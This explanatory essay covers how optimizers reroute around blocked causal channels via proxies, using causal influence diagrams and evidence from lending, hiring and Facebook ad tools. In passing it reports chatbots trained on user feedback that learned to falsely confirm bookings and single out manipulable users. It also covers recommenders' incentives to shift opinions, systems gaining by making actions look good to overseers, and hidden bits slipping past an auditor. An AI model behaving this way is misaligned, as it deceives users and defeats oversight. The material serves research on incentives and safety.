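# How optimizers route around blocked causal channels through redundant proxies

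## Channels, proxies and optimizers

Designers of automated systems sometimes need to keep a system from using a particular variable. The law may require a lender to keep race out of its credit decisions. The operator of a recommender system, software that picks what each user sees, may want to hold people's attention without changing their opinions. A *channel* is a causal route by which a variable affects a decision, or by which a decision affects an outcome, and a *block* is any measure meant to stop a system from using one. Blocks often fail because the system can use other variables or routes instead. Postcodes and surnames carry information about race, and a recommender can change opinions in many ways. A *proxy* is a variable that can stand in for another because the two correlate. A system reroutes around a block when it gets the same result through proxies or other paths.

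### Causal graphs and optimizers

In a causal graph, each node is a variable, and an arrow from A to B means that changing A, with everything else fixed, changes B. Hammond, Everitt and colleagues use a garden sprinkler as an example in their series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*. Turning the sprinkler on today changes how green the grass is tomorrow, but making the grass green tomorrow doesn't affect the sprinkler today, so the arrow runs from sprinkler to grass.

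A path is a chain of such arrows. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) uses a graph from the computer scientist Judea Pearl in which a burglar and a small earthquake each have an arrow into an alarm, and the alarm has an arrow into a phone call from the security company. The burglar affects the call only through the alarm. This makes the channel easy to block, because disconnecting the alarm removes the burglar's influence on the call.

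Correlation is weaker than causation, so a variable can be an excellent predictor of a result and still be useless for producing it. The same paper gives an example. Exercise makes people fit and also dirties their gym clothes, so dirty clothes correlate with fitness, and a system could use them to estimate how fit someone is. But rubbing mud into the clothes would not make anyone fitter.

An *optimizer* is any process that searches for what scores best on an objective, such as a learning algorithm, an agent that plans its actions, or a firm that tries out prices. It doesn't need intent. The algorithm that trains a credit model adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce its prediction errors, and any variable that helps gains weight. *Classification*, a chapter in Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fair machine learning, gives the example of an imaginary start-up that predicts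 income from DNA. DNA encodes ancestry, which correlates with income in some countries, so the model ends up using ancestry "simply because it is an available route to improving accuracy", and deleting a few genetic markers would not prevent this.

### The two directions of rerouting

Everitt and colleagues ask which variables an optimizer would gain from observing and which it would gain from controlling. Rerouting can happen through the variables it observes before a decision or the ones it influences afterward.

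A decision can use information about a hidden variable through its proxies. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes a bank that trains a model on twenty years of loan data that doesn't include skin colour. The model learns that people in postcode F-67075 often defaulted and uses the postcode to predict default. If most residents there belong to one ethnic group, the bank's decisions depend on ethnicity, though the bank holds no record of it. *Redundant encoding* is the presence of the same information in several variables. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) lists it among the ways to defeat a policy of ignoring race or sex.

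Language models have already learned many associations that can serve as proxies. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) replaced the applicant's race in a loan prompt with the name of a university, either Brigham Young or Howard, a historically Black institution. In three of the five open-source models, the gap in interest rates between the two was larger than the 13.1 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) that earlier research had measured in human lending. Part of that gap may have other causes, because the two universities differ in more than the race of their students.

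On the effect side, a decision reaches a forbidden outcome by another path. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots to earn a thumbs-up from simulated users. In one setting, the chatbot's booking tool failed, and users tended to rate it badly if it admitted the error. Training taught the chatbot to avoid the bad rating by claiming that the booking had gone through, casting doubt on whether the trip was a good idea, or carrying on as if it had never tried to book. A rule against false confirmations would have blocked only the first of these.

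Recommenders are the standard worry here. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, point out that some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, so a system that maximises long-term engagement has an incentive to move users towards them. Later theory calls this an instrumental control incentive, because influencing users' tastes is a means to a higher score. In their simulation, a recommender trained for long-term engagement drove users' preferences to one spot. A recommender that ignored later engagement did the same to a lesser degree, so a system can shift preferences even without an incentive to do so.

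Two field experiments show effects arriving by paths that are easy to overlook. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) followed a platform's campaign to promote social good. The recommender learned from how people behaved during the campaign, and the platform became more engaging, an effect that outlasted the campaign. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier (2026) randomly assigned active American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed. The algorithmic feed led people to follow conservative activist accounts, and they kept following them after switching the algorithm off, so it could still affect their political attitudes through the accounts they followed. The algorithm need not have sought out this second path, so a designer has to worry about effects outlasting a block even when no search is at work.

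### Four kinds of block

- Remove the input. The designer deletes the variable from the data, so that the system never receives it.
- Erase the information. The designer alters the remaining variables, or the model's internal representation of them, until nobody can work out the hidden variable from what is left.
- Forbid or penalise the behaviour. The designer rules out certain acts or charges a cost for them. The system may then settle on the closest act that the rule does not cover, which AI safety writers call the nearest unblocked strategy.
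- Remove the incentive. The designer changes the objective so that the result no longer raises the score. One proposal for question-answering systems, the counterfactual oracle, rewards the system only for answers that nobody reads, so that it earns nothing by making its own predictions come true.

### A worked example

The simplest way to block a channel is to remove an input, and a small calculation shows what can go wrong. Let Z be an attribute that equals +1 or −1 with equal chance, and let the target Y be Z plus random noise that averages zero. A model given Z uses it as its prediction of Y, so its average prediction is +1 in one group and −1 in the other, a gap of 2.

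After Z is removed, a proxy K remains, which equals Z 90% of the time. The prediction with the smallest squared error is the average of Y given the model's inputs. When K is +1, Z is +1 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1, so that average is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. When K is −1, it is −0.8. The best predictor is therefore 0.8K.

In the group where Z is +1, K is right nine times in ten, so the average prediction is 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.64. In the other group it is −0.64. The gap between the groups is therefore 1.28, or 64% of the original. The optimizer uses K because it reduces the error. A model that ignored K would predict 0 for everybody, with a squared error of 1 on top of the noise, and using K cuts this to 0.36.

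Suppose the data contain five such proxies, independent of one another once Z is fixed. Each proxy that reads +1 multiplies the odds that Z is +1 by nine (0.9 divided by 0.1), and each that reads −1 divides them by nine. If four read +1 and one reads −1, the odds are 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 to 1, and the best prediction is (729 − 1)/(729 + 1) = 0.997. For a person whose Z is +1, the possibilities are these:

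| Proxies that match Z | Probability | Odds that Z is +1 | Best prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59.05% | 59,049 to 1 | +1.000 |
| 4 | 32.81% | 729 to 1 | +0.997 |
| 3 | 7.29% | 9 to 1 | +0.800 |
| 2 | 0.81% | 1 to 9 | −0.800 |
| 1 | 0.045% | 1 to 729 | −0.997 |
| 0 | 0.001% | 1 to 59,049 | −1.000 |

Weighting each prediction by its probability gives an average of 0.969. The other group's average is −0.969 by symmetry, so the gap is about 1.94, roughly 97% of the original. A linear regression, which can only add up the five readings with fixed weights, still restores about 90%.

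Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, derives this additive rule for a simplified classifier that relies on shortcuts, which are cues, such as an image's background, that predict the label in training but may not later. A cue that is right with probability p contributes log(p/(1 − p)), regardless of how many other cues there are. Weak cues can therefore add up. A proxy that matches Z only 60% of the time restores 4% of the gap by itself, but with linear regression twenty-five of them restore about half, and a hundred restore about 80%.

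Proxies add up only to the extent that they are independent. Five copies of one proxy restore 64%, the same as a single copy, and real variables often overlap, as postcode and school district do. Counting proxies without checking how much each adds to the rest therefore gives a poor estimate of the danger.

Inspecting variables one at a time misleads in the opposite way. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026), a paper on lending models, distinguishes simple proxies, which are single features linked to a protected characteristic, from complex proxies, which are sets of features jointly linked to it. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) shows a complex proxy forming in anonymised résumés. The researchers planted social markers in the résumés and scored how well a model could recover the applicant's gender, with 1 being perfect. The score was 0.47 with no markers and did not change when they added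 languages. Activities raised it to 0.77, volunteering to 0.86 and hobbies to 0.98.

In the calculation with Z, rerouting can never restore more than the whole gap. In other set-ups, removing legitimate predictors along with the forbidden one can widen the gap, leaving a group worse off than if nothing had been blocked. *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a course text for Stanford's MS&E 125, simulates loan applicants with a protected attribute, a repayment ability that does not depend on it, and a proxy such as a ZIP code that reflects both. The gap between the two groups' average predictions was 0.105 for a model that used all three variables and 0.147 for a model that used only the proxy. The text attributes the increase to the model's heavier reliance on the proxy to reconstruct the protected attribute. That explains at most part of the increase, because the second model had also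 lost repayment ability and had to infer it from the ZIP code, which also reflects the protected attribute. By a linear approximation, removing only the protected attribute would have shrunk the gap to about 0.04.

### When rerouting happens

An optimizer routes around a blocked channel only if the objective still rewards the result, another route is open, and the search can find that route.

Two imaginary universities in Everitt and colleagues' paper show how much the objective matters. Both consider an applicant's choice of department, which correlates with gender. One university wants the right number of students in each department and would gain nothing from knowing an applicant's gender. The other secretly wants more students of one gender, and the choice of department is a useful proxy for that purpose. The data and the causal path from gender to admission are the same in both cases.

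Open routes are common in large datasets but not universal. *Classification* notes that some studies use small sets of features that researchers chose to be roughly independent of each other, and a sensitive attribute may then have no good redundant encoding. In the résumé experiment, for example, gender was as hard to recover when languages were the only markers as when there were no markers.

A weak search is the least dependable of the three safeguards. Williams and colleagues began with a chatbot that behaved almost entirely well because of its safety training, and their method explored only by randomly sampling the chatbot's own replies. Harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds of training. When only 2% of the simulated users were open to manipulation, the chatbot learned to identify them and behaved properly with the rest.

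A better search also extracts more information from the same proxy. Dasanaike (2026), in *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, compared language models with the standard statistical method for guessing ethnicity, which combines surname and place of residence. On voter records from Florida and North Carolina, the standard method was right 68.2% of the time, while the best language model, working from names, was right up to 84.7% of the time. A lender that had decided names were safe to leave in its data because of the older method's accuracy would need to reassess that decision.

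## Drawing the causal graph and finding every route

Disconnecting the alarm stopped the burglar from triggering the phone call because the alarm was the only route between them. Most systems have more than one route, so a designer who wants to block a channel has to start by listing every route. The usual tool for this is a *causal influence diagram*, a causal graph in which each node is a decision, a utility or an ordinary variable.

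### Causal influence diagrams

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) requires the graph to be acyclic, meaning no chain of arrows leads back to its start. A decision node is something the system chooses. A utility node is a quantity that counts towards the system's score, and no arrows leave it. An arrow into a decision node means the system knows the variable the arrow comes from when it chooses. Every other arrow has its usual causal meaning.

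One of the two running examples is a recommender whose decision is which posts to show and whose utility is the user's clicks. The user has original opinions, and the system observes a model of them. The posts and the original opinions together produce the user's influenced opinions. The posts affect clicks directly, because people click on what interests them, and also through the influenced opinions.

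The diagram shows which variables affect which, and a *structural causal influence model* also specifies by how much. It gives each variable a random noise term, independent of the others, for everything the graph leaves out. It also gives each ordinary or utility node a function that computes its value from its noise term and the nodes with arrows into it. The decision has no function until someone supplies a policy, a rule that turns what the system observes into a choice. With a policy in place, one can compute the expected score and the effect of an intervention, which sets a variable to a chosen value and leaves the functions of all other variables unchanged. An optimal policy is one that maximizes the expected score.

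### Which variables the system gains from controlling

The system has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable X if its score depends on how its decision affects X. To check this, take an optimal policy and keep everything as it is, except that X takes the value that some other decision d would have given it. The incentive exists if, for every optimal policy, there is some d for which the expected score changes.

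Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it has a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node. In the recommender's diagram, the influenced opinions and the clicks lie on such a path. The original opinions also affect clicks but are not on such a path, because the posts cannot change them. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) give a similar example from chess in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*. A program would benefit if its opponent resigned immediately, but that benefit does not affect its play if no move can make the opponent resign.

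The criterion is *sound*, which means that if the path is missing, no choice of functions and probabilities can create the incentive. Without the path, either the decision cannot affect X or X cannot affect the score, so swapping in another value of X that the decision could have produced does not change the score. The criterion is also *complete*, which means that if the path exists, at least one choice of functions creates the incentive. For example, the incentive exists when the decision is 0 or 1 and every variable along the path copies the one before it.

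A path therefore shows that an incentive is possible, but whether it exists and how the system responds depend on the numbers. Suppose the recommender can show an apolitical post, which gets 0.50 clicks on average from users' existing interests, or a political post, which gets 0.30. The political post also changes users' opinions, and users whose opinions have changed give *b* extra clicks to whatever they see.

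| Extra clicks *b* | Apolitical post earns | Political post earns | Incentive on opinions? | Post shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | No | Apolitical |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | Yes | Apolitical |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.55 | Yes | Political |

The graph is the same in all three rows. In the middle row the incentive exists because an apolitical post would earn 0.60 from users whose opinions had already changed. The recommender doesn't act on it, because only the political post changes opinions, and that post loses more clicks than it gains. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, points out that nobody has established how often an incentive exists when the graph permits one, and that the graph doesn't show how strong the incentive is.

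The control criterion also leaves out side effects, such as the shifts in taste that a recommender can cause without an incentive to. Carey gives a broader criterion that includes them. A system's pursuit of its score can change X whenever X and a utility node are both downstream of the decision, even if X doesn't affect the utility. A designer who cares about changes in opinions, even those the system has no incentive to cause, should list those routes too.

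### Which variables the decision responds to

To keep information out of a decision, the designer has to look at the routes into it. A policy responds to X if an intervention on X would change the decision in some circumstances. There is a *response incentive* on X if every policy that achieves the best score responds to X.

A response incentive requires both a means and a reason to respond. Carey and colleagues give the example of a lecturer who wants good test results and must decide whether to put a lecture online. The lecturer knows how many graduate students are in the class, and this number affects attendance, so there is a response incentive on it. The lecturer also knows what reviewers thought of a recent paper, but that doesn't affect the test results. Student illness does affect them, but the lecturer can't know about it in advance.

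To decide whether an observation is useful, one checks whether it carries information about the score beyond what the other observations provide. Information can travel along a path against the direction of the arrows as well as with it:

- In a chain A → B → C or a fork A ← B → C, A is informative about C until the system knows B.
- In a collider A → B ← C, A is uninformative about C until the system learns B or something that B affects. Burglaries and earthquakes are unrelated, but once the alarm has gone off, news of an earthquake makes a burglary less likely.

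An observation is useless if, given the decision and the other observations, these rules close every path from it to the utilities that the decision can affect. The designer deletes the arrow from each useless observation into the decision. Everitt and colleagues prove that a response incentive on X is possible if and only if a directed path from X to the decision remains after all such deletions.

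Their example is a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In this imaginary population, race affects which high school a student attends, the school affects the quality of the student's education, and that determines the grade. Gender has no effect on grades, so the arrow from gender to the prediction is removed. The arrow from high school stays, which leaves the path race → high school → prediction. Every optimal predictor may then be counterfactually unfair with respect to race, meaning that changing an applicant's race would change the prediction.

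Removing high school from the inputs eliminates the response incentive, but the proof covers only the inputs in the diagram. Everitt and colleagues warn that an unanticipated proxy could still give the predictor access to race.

Colliders make such proxies easy to overlook. Suppose one column of a dataset records a fair coin flip, and another records whether the coin matches the applicant's group, with one group coded as heads and the other as tails. Neither column alone helps predict the group, but the two together determine it exactly.

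The response criterion also covers only causal influence. Suppose a rule forbids an employer from using applicants' mother tongue, and family origin affects both mother tongue and surname. Changing someone's mother tongue would not change their surname, so there is no directed path from mother tongue to surname and no response incentive. But the employer could guess an applicant's mother tongue from their surname. If the rule is meant to prevent this too, the designer has to close the fork through family origin.

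### Counting routes and cutting them

You can count the directed routes from the decision to utility in a finished graph by working backwards from the utility node. The utility node gets a 1, and every other node gets the sum of the numbers on the nodes its arrows lead to. The decision's number is the number of routes.

The number of variables to block can be much smaller than the number of routes. Suppose a decision D has arrows to A, B and C, which all have arrows to M. M has arrows to E and F, which both have arrows to the utility U. All six routes from D to U pass through M, so blocking M is enough. Blocking a variable here means stopping the decision from affecting it, for example by holding it fixed.

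A *vertex cut* is a set of intermediate variables that contains at least one variable from every route. By Menger's theorem (1927), the smallest cut has as many variables as the largest collection of routes that share no intermediate variable, provided no arrow runs directly from the decision to the utility. Adding an arrow from B to F to the graph above creates a seventh route, D → B → F → U. This route shares no intermediate variable with D → A → M → E → U, so blocking a single variable cannot stop every route. Blocking both M and F stops all seven.

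The theorem helps in judging someone else's block. If the graph has three separate routes, a block on two variables must leave at least one route open, however well it works on those two.

A direct arrow from D to U adds a third route to a graph that already has D → A → U and D → B → U. Let A and B each equal D, and let U = 2A + 3B + D.

| Variables held fixed | Increase in U when D rises by 1 |
|---|---|
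| None | 6 |
| A | 4 |
| B | 3 |
| A and B | 1 |

Without the direct arrow, A and B would form a cut and the last row would be 0, but no set of intermediate variables can cut the direct route, because it doesn't pass through any. Menger's theorem also has a version for arrows, which implies that separating D from U requires cutting three arrows, one on each route. Cutting the direct arrow means changing the decision or the utility itself. This is a serious drawback for a recommender, because the arrow from posts to clicks includes the effect the designer wants, people clicking on posts that interest them.

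Carey extends the control criterion from single variables to sets. A diagram admits an incentive on a set if at least one route passes through a member of the set, whereas a cut has to block every route. In the example, the system has an incentive to control A, but holding A fixed removes only a third of the system's influence on U.

### Variables hidden inside arrows

An arrow from posts to clicks means only that the graph has no variable between them. The posts might still lead to clicks by changing users' mood or getting them into the habit of opening the app at night. If the designer adds mood to the graph, the arrow becomes posts → mood → clicks, and mood meets the criterion for a control incentive. The earlier graph was also correct, but it couldn't show this incentive because it left out mood.

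A designer can expand any arrow this way, including the new ones. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) accepts that one can always add more variables, and concludes that the considerations guiding the choice of variables will not usually single out one set. A designer who has listed every route in a graph may therefore have missed routes that exist in the world.

Leaving an arrow out is a stronger claim than drawing one. If the designer draws only D → A → U and D → B → U, the graph implies that D cannot affect U once A and B are fixed. If an unlisted variable also carries an effect from D to U, that claim is false and the cut through A and B fails. The designer can test the claim by holding A and B fixed and varying D. In the numerical example, U would still change by 1, which would reveal the remaining route. If U did not change, that would be weaker evidence that no route remains,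 because two unlisted routes with opposite effects can cancel out, and untested decisions might have effects that the tested ones lacked.

The designer also has to decide how much detail to include in the graph. *Causes and Explanations* shows that a model's level of detail can change which events count as causes, and calls the choice of model ultimately subjective. Suppose a designer represents people's opinions with a single node, a score from left to right, and keeps the recommender from moving it. The recommender could still make people angrier about the views they already hold, because the block covers only what the score measures.

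*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives practical advice on choosing variables. They should include whatever the designer cares about, either for its own sake or as a means of influence. It should be clear how to measure each variable and how to intervene on it. Its possible values should be mutually exclusive and cover every case, and no value of one variable should logically rule out a value of another. "User wellbeing" does not meet the intervention requirement until someone says what would count as changing it.

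### Choosing between graphs

Even with a fixed list of variables, data may fit several graphs. In Carey's garden sprinkler example, the sprinkler is on half the time, and the grass is healthy with probability 0.9 when it is on and 0.1 when it is off. These figures fit an arrow from sprinkler to grass and an arrow from grass to sprinkler equally well. An intervention, such as planting healthy grass, distinguishes the two graphs. The chance that the sprinkler is on stays at 0.5 if the arrow runs from sprinkler to grass, but rises to 0.9 if it runs the other way.

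Experiments that vary only the system's decision can't always show which routes exist. In another of Carey's examples, a system chooses D to be 0 or 1, and a variable W always takes the same value as D. In one version the utility is W + D, so W is on a route to utility and has a control incentive. In the other the utility is 2D, and W is a side effect. The two versions produce identical data whatever policy the system follows, so someone has to intervene on W to tell them apart. With D at 1 and W forced to 0, the utility is 1 in the first version and 2 in the second. A company that tests only different recommendation policies may therefore be unable to learn whether opinions are a route to clicks or a by-product. Measuring how much influence travels along one path can also require assumptions that no experiment can check.

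Two causal diagrams of the same program can also lead to opposite conclusions. Carey describes a Q-learner, a program that estimates how much reward each action will bring and picks the action with the highest estimate. If the diagram uses the actual reward as the utility, the next state of the world lies on the path from action to utility, and the diagram shows an incentive to control that state. If it uses the estimate instead, the next state is no longer on the path, and the diagram shows no such incentive. The program behaves identically in both cases, and any harm it does to the next state may still be finely tuned to its objective.

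Kenton and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in a fix that Everitt and colleagues had proposed for the recommender. The fix rewarded the recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that no path ran through the influenced opinions. But developers commonly train such a model on past behaviour. If people had reacted to posts differently, the data would have been different, and so would the predictions and the posts the recommender learned to show. On that reading, the recommender adapts to how its posts influence people. Everitt and colleagues had asked only for a prediction of what the original user would click, but the same diagram represents both cases.

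To remove the ambiguity, Kenton and colleagues add a second layer of nodes for *mechanisms*, the rules by which each variable depends on the ones before it. They conclude that the graphical criteria are reliable only when no arrow leads into the mechanism of a non-decision variable. They also count the training process as part of the agent, because a trained model with frozen parameters no longer adapts when the effects of its actions change. A diagram of the deployed recommender alone can therefore miss routes that run through its training data.

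### Several decisions

The criteria above apply to a system that makes one decision or chooses its whole policy at once. When a system makes several decisions separately, its incentive at one can depend on what it does at another. Carey's example is a lock with the combination 9-9, where the system sets one digit and then the other. The system has an incentive to control the second digit if the first is 9, but not if the first is 8, because then the lock stays shut whatever the second digit is.

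*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) applies Koller and Milch's older graphical test for whether the best rule at one decision can depend on the rule at another. For control and response incentives, Carey proves that a cautious shortcut works, which is to treat every other decision as an ordinary variable and apply the single-decision criterion. If this rules out an incentive, no policy at the other decisions can create it.

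*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of analysis to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards over many steps. Under ordinary training, the system has a control incentive over the states and rewards of the current step and all later ones. When training instead rewards each action only for its immediate result and for an overseer's opinion of how useful it will be later, the system has no control incentive over later states and rewards. It still has one over the overseer's approval, so it can gain by making an action look better than it is.

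A system that forgets an observation can sometimes recover it from its own earlier decisions. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) gave the first complete test of which observations can be useful across several decisions. It applies to soluble diagrams, in which the system remembers everything important from earlier decisions, and it left control and response incentives to future work. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) studied systems that can forget. In the paper's simplest case, the system sees a coin flip when it makes its first decision. When it makes its second, it sees only the first decision, and it earns 1 for naming the side the coin landed on. Guessing would earn 0.5 on average, but the system can use its first decision to record the result and earn 1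 every time. Hiding the coin from the second decision therefore achieves nothing unless the designer also hides the first decision or prevents it from depending on the coin.

Such notes can be hard to spot. Carey's thesis describes a system that has to pass a bit through two decisions in a row. The first decision flips the bit if a separate, secret bit is 1, and the next decision flips it back. The original bit arrives intact, but a later decision that can see both messages learns the secret bit by checking whether they differ. An auditor who checked only whether the original bit arrived correctly would find nothing wrong. Constructions like this have so far prevented a complete criterion for systems that forget.

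### Learning the graph

*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says a causal diagram can come from a standard template, prior knowledge, or an algorithm that learns the structure. Everitt and colleagues note that much of the diagram often follows from the system's design, because the designer knows what the system observes and what it is rewarded for. Arrows that represent effects in the outside world, such as the effect of posts on opinions, are harder to establish.

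*A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) offers an algorithm for building an influence diagram from a causal graph and a list of the variables that contribute value of their own. The algorithm adds a value node for each listed variable, with arrows into the node from that variable and from the variables it directly affects. Variables that contribute no value of their own get no value node, but they may still matter as means, so a designer looking for control incentives should keep them in the graph.

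*CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language-model agents can find the causal graph by experiment. It uses randomly generated causal systems, so agents can't rely on what they already know about the world, and it scores whether an agent solved the problem separately from whether it recovered the right mechanism. Agents recovered more accurate structures when they combined observation with intervention, and even strong agents had difficulty with intervention alone. Agents also tended to stop too early, and making them check their answers for consistency helped. For someone building a block, the mechanism score matters more than the overall success rate, because an agent can predict an outcome correctly from a graph that lacks one of the routes to it.

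*Causal Discovery Bench* (2026) adds a budget. Its agents have to find the direct causes of one variable and estimate their effects, and each experimental case uses more of the budget than an observed one. Designers of real systems face the same trade-off, because logs of past behaviour are much easier to get than data from interventions on users.

*Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (2026) argues that language models should not supply arrows or their directions, because it is hard to tell whether their answers come from evidence or from associations in text. It recommends using them to inspect data and explain methods, and leaving causal claims to formal algorithms, explicit assumptions and human experts. That rule may be too strict when the model is only looking for missed routes. If it wrongly suggests that mood might carry an effect, this leads to an unnecessary experiment, but trusting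 its mistaken assurance that mood carries none can leave a route open.

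## Removing an input: evidence from advertising, credit, hiring and insurance

Researchers in fair machine learning call the removal of a protected attribute from a system's inputs *fairness through unawareness*. The idea is that a decision-maker who doesn't know someone's race or sex can't treat them differently because of it. Researchers have measured what happened when an advertising platform, lenders, employers and insurers had to work without a variable.

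In 2011, Dwork and colleagues gave the example of a credit card company that used a tracking network to decide which cards to show new visitors to its website. The network collected data on people's browsing history, location and shopping habits, and used it to sort them into 66 groups. One group was people aged 25 to 44 with children and some college education, whose median household income was just over $50,000. A company that chooses cards by group can steer minority customers towards worse cards without recording anyone's race, because the details that define the groups redundantly encode race. In redlining, an older practice of the same kind, a lender refuses to do business in certain neighbourhoods because of who lives there.

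Their remedy puts the constraint on the decisions and leaves the inputs alone. Someone outside the company, such as a regulator, defines a distance d(x, y) between 0 and 1 for how much two people differ in ways that matter for the task. The company's rule M gives each person a probability of each outcome, and it must satisfy

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If two applicants are 0.1 apart and one sees the better card with probability 0.7, the other must see it with probability between 0.6 and 0.8. If the distance depends only on creditworthiness, two equally creditworthy people from different neighbourhoods are at distance 0 and must have the same chances, so the company can't use the neighbourhood as a proxy. The hard part is agreeing on the distance, and Dwork and colleagues call this one of the most challenging aspects of their framework.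 A gap between groups can also remain if the distance treats their members as very different.

### Facebook's audience tool

Facebook's Lookalike Audiences tool takes a list of people from an advertiser, the *source audience*, and finds other users who resemble them. In March 2018 the National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued Facebook for allowing discrimination in housing ads. Under a settlement in March 2019, Facebook built a modified tool, Special Ad Audiences, for housing, job and credit ads. According to ProPublica, the new algorithm ignores the profile fields for age, gender, relationship status, religious views, school, political views, "interested in" and zip code.

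Facebook kept the old tool for other ads, so outsiders could compare an algorithm with and without the inputs. Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues made this comparison between October and December 2019 in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* (2019). To study gender, they took seven lists of 10,000 people from New York's voter records, with the share of men ranging from 0% to 100%. They gave each list to both tools, and each tool returned an audience of about 2.3 million Americans. They then paid to show the same ad to both audiences and recorded who saw it. They used a neutral ad for Google's search engine because Facebook automatically detects job, housing and credit ads, which could not use the old tool.

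With an all-female source audience, women made up 96.1% of the people who saw the ad through the old tool and 91.2% through the new one. With an all-male source audience, men made up over 99% with the old tool and over 95% with the new one. Switching from the female to the male source audience therefore raised the share of men by about 95 percentage points with the old tool and about 86 with the new one, so removing the inputs eliminated roughly a tenth of the skew.

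The results for age were similar. The researchers made six lists, each from a single age bracket, and both tools produced audiences with ages similar to those in the lists. The tools differed most for the list of people aged 65 and over, where the new tool's audience was up to six years younger on average.

Facebook doesn't tell advertisers the race of the people they reach, so the researchers estimated it from audience sizes. They used North Carolina's voter records, which include race, to build large reference lists of Black and white voters. Facebook estimates how many people an ad could reach each day and lets advertisers exclude a list. In one example, an ad aimed at the white reference list could reach 81,000 people. An ad aimed at the audience under study could reach 397,000, or 360,000 after excluding the white list. The audience therefore contained about 37,000 of the 81,000 white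 voters, or 46%. The researchers used the same method for party registration.

| Source audience | Tool | Share of the same group in the audience | Share of the other group in the audience | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black voters | Old | 61.0% | 16.0% | 3.8 |
| Black voters | New | 62.3% | 12.3% | 5.1 |
| White voters | Old | 42.0% | 16.9% | 2.5 |
| White voters | New | 35.8% | 10.4% | 3.4 |
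| Democrats | Old | 51.6% | 31.8% | 1.6 |
| Democrats | New | 42.2% | 25.8% | 1.6 |
| Republicans | Old | 50.0% | 28.1% | 1.8 |
| Republicans | New | 47.0% | 25.0% | 1.9 |

By the ratio in the last column, the new tool was at least as skewed as the old one in every case. When Sapiezynski and colleagues repeated the race test with different random lists, the new tool was slightly but significantly more skewed than the old one for Black source audiences, with no significant difference for white ones. The race and party results are weaker evidence than the gender results, because most people in the audiences were not in the voter records, so their race and party are unknown.

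The researchers also used the new tool as an employer might, to find people similar to current staff. They generated 12 million possible Facebook staff email addresses, about 11,000 of which matched real users, and gave them to the tool. When they ran a job ad to the resulting audience, 88% of the people it reached were men, compared with 54% for an audience that the tool built from random Americans. Men aged 25 to 34 made up 48% of the first audience and 15% of the second. The first audience was also more male than Facebook's own workforce, which was 63% male. The tool did not use people's zip codes, yet ProPublica, which helped design the research, reported that half of the first audience lived in California, where Facebook has its headquarters, compared with 2% of the second.

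An algorithm built to find people who resemble a list of women will select for whatever women have in common, and Facebook's user data contains many substitutes for the gender field. Sapiezynski and colleagues do not believe that Facebook built the tool incorrectly or broke the settlement.

Ad delivery is a second route. After an advertiser chooses an audience, another algorithm decides which members see the ad, based on how likely they seem to respond. The researchers ran three job ads to an audience that the new tool had built from random Americans. Men made up 54% of the people who saw the generic ad, 66% of those who saw an ad for jobs in artificial intelligence and 28% of those who saw an ad for supermarket jobs. The settlement had not removed this route, so it would have remained even if the audience tool had been blocked perfectly.

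Removing gender also took away one way to correct the skew. A construction workers' union near Chicago told ProPublica that it wanted diverse apprentices. Several of its ads featured women, but about two thirds of the people who saw them were men. The union couldn't ask for a more balanced audience because the new system doesn't let advertisers target by gender. Alan Mislove, who co-wrote the study, called this an unintended consequence.

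Some advertisers could avoid the block by not declaring that their ads were for jobs or housing. ProPublica bought dozens of such undeclared ads, and Facebook's classifier missed most of them, so ProPublica could still target them by age and gender through the old system. Facebook said it tightened its checks on December 4, 2019, and would have caught the ads after that date.

The results are also relevant to regulation. In 2019 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed to protect banks and landlords from liability for an algorithm's unequal effects if its inputs didn't include protected attributes or close proxies such as zip codes. Facebook's new tool ignored gender and zip codes, but its audiences were still heavily skewed.

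### Employers who could not ask about criminal records

A manager reading an application for a shop job has only a page or two of information, far less than Facebook has on each user. "Ban the box" laws remove the box that asks whether the applicant has a criminal record. Supporters hoped the laws would help Black men in particular, because they are more likely to have a record. But employers who can no longer see records might instead use race to guess who has one, which would hurt Black men without records.

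Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, tested this by sending about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after the laws took effect there in 2015. The jobs were low-wage and entry-level, mostly at shop and restaurant chains. The applications came in pairs, one with a distinctively Black name and one with a distinctively white name. The researchers randomly varied whether the applicant had a felony conviction or an employment gap, and whether he had a high school diploma or a GED, a certificate for people who left school without a diploma.

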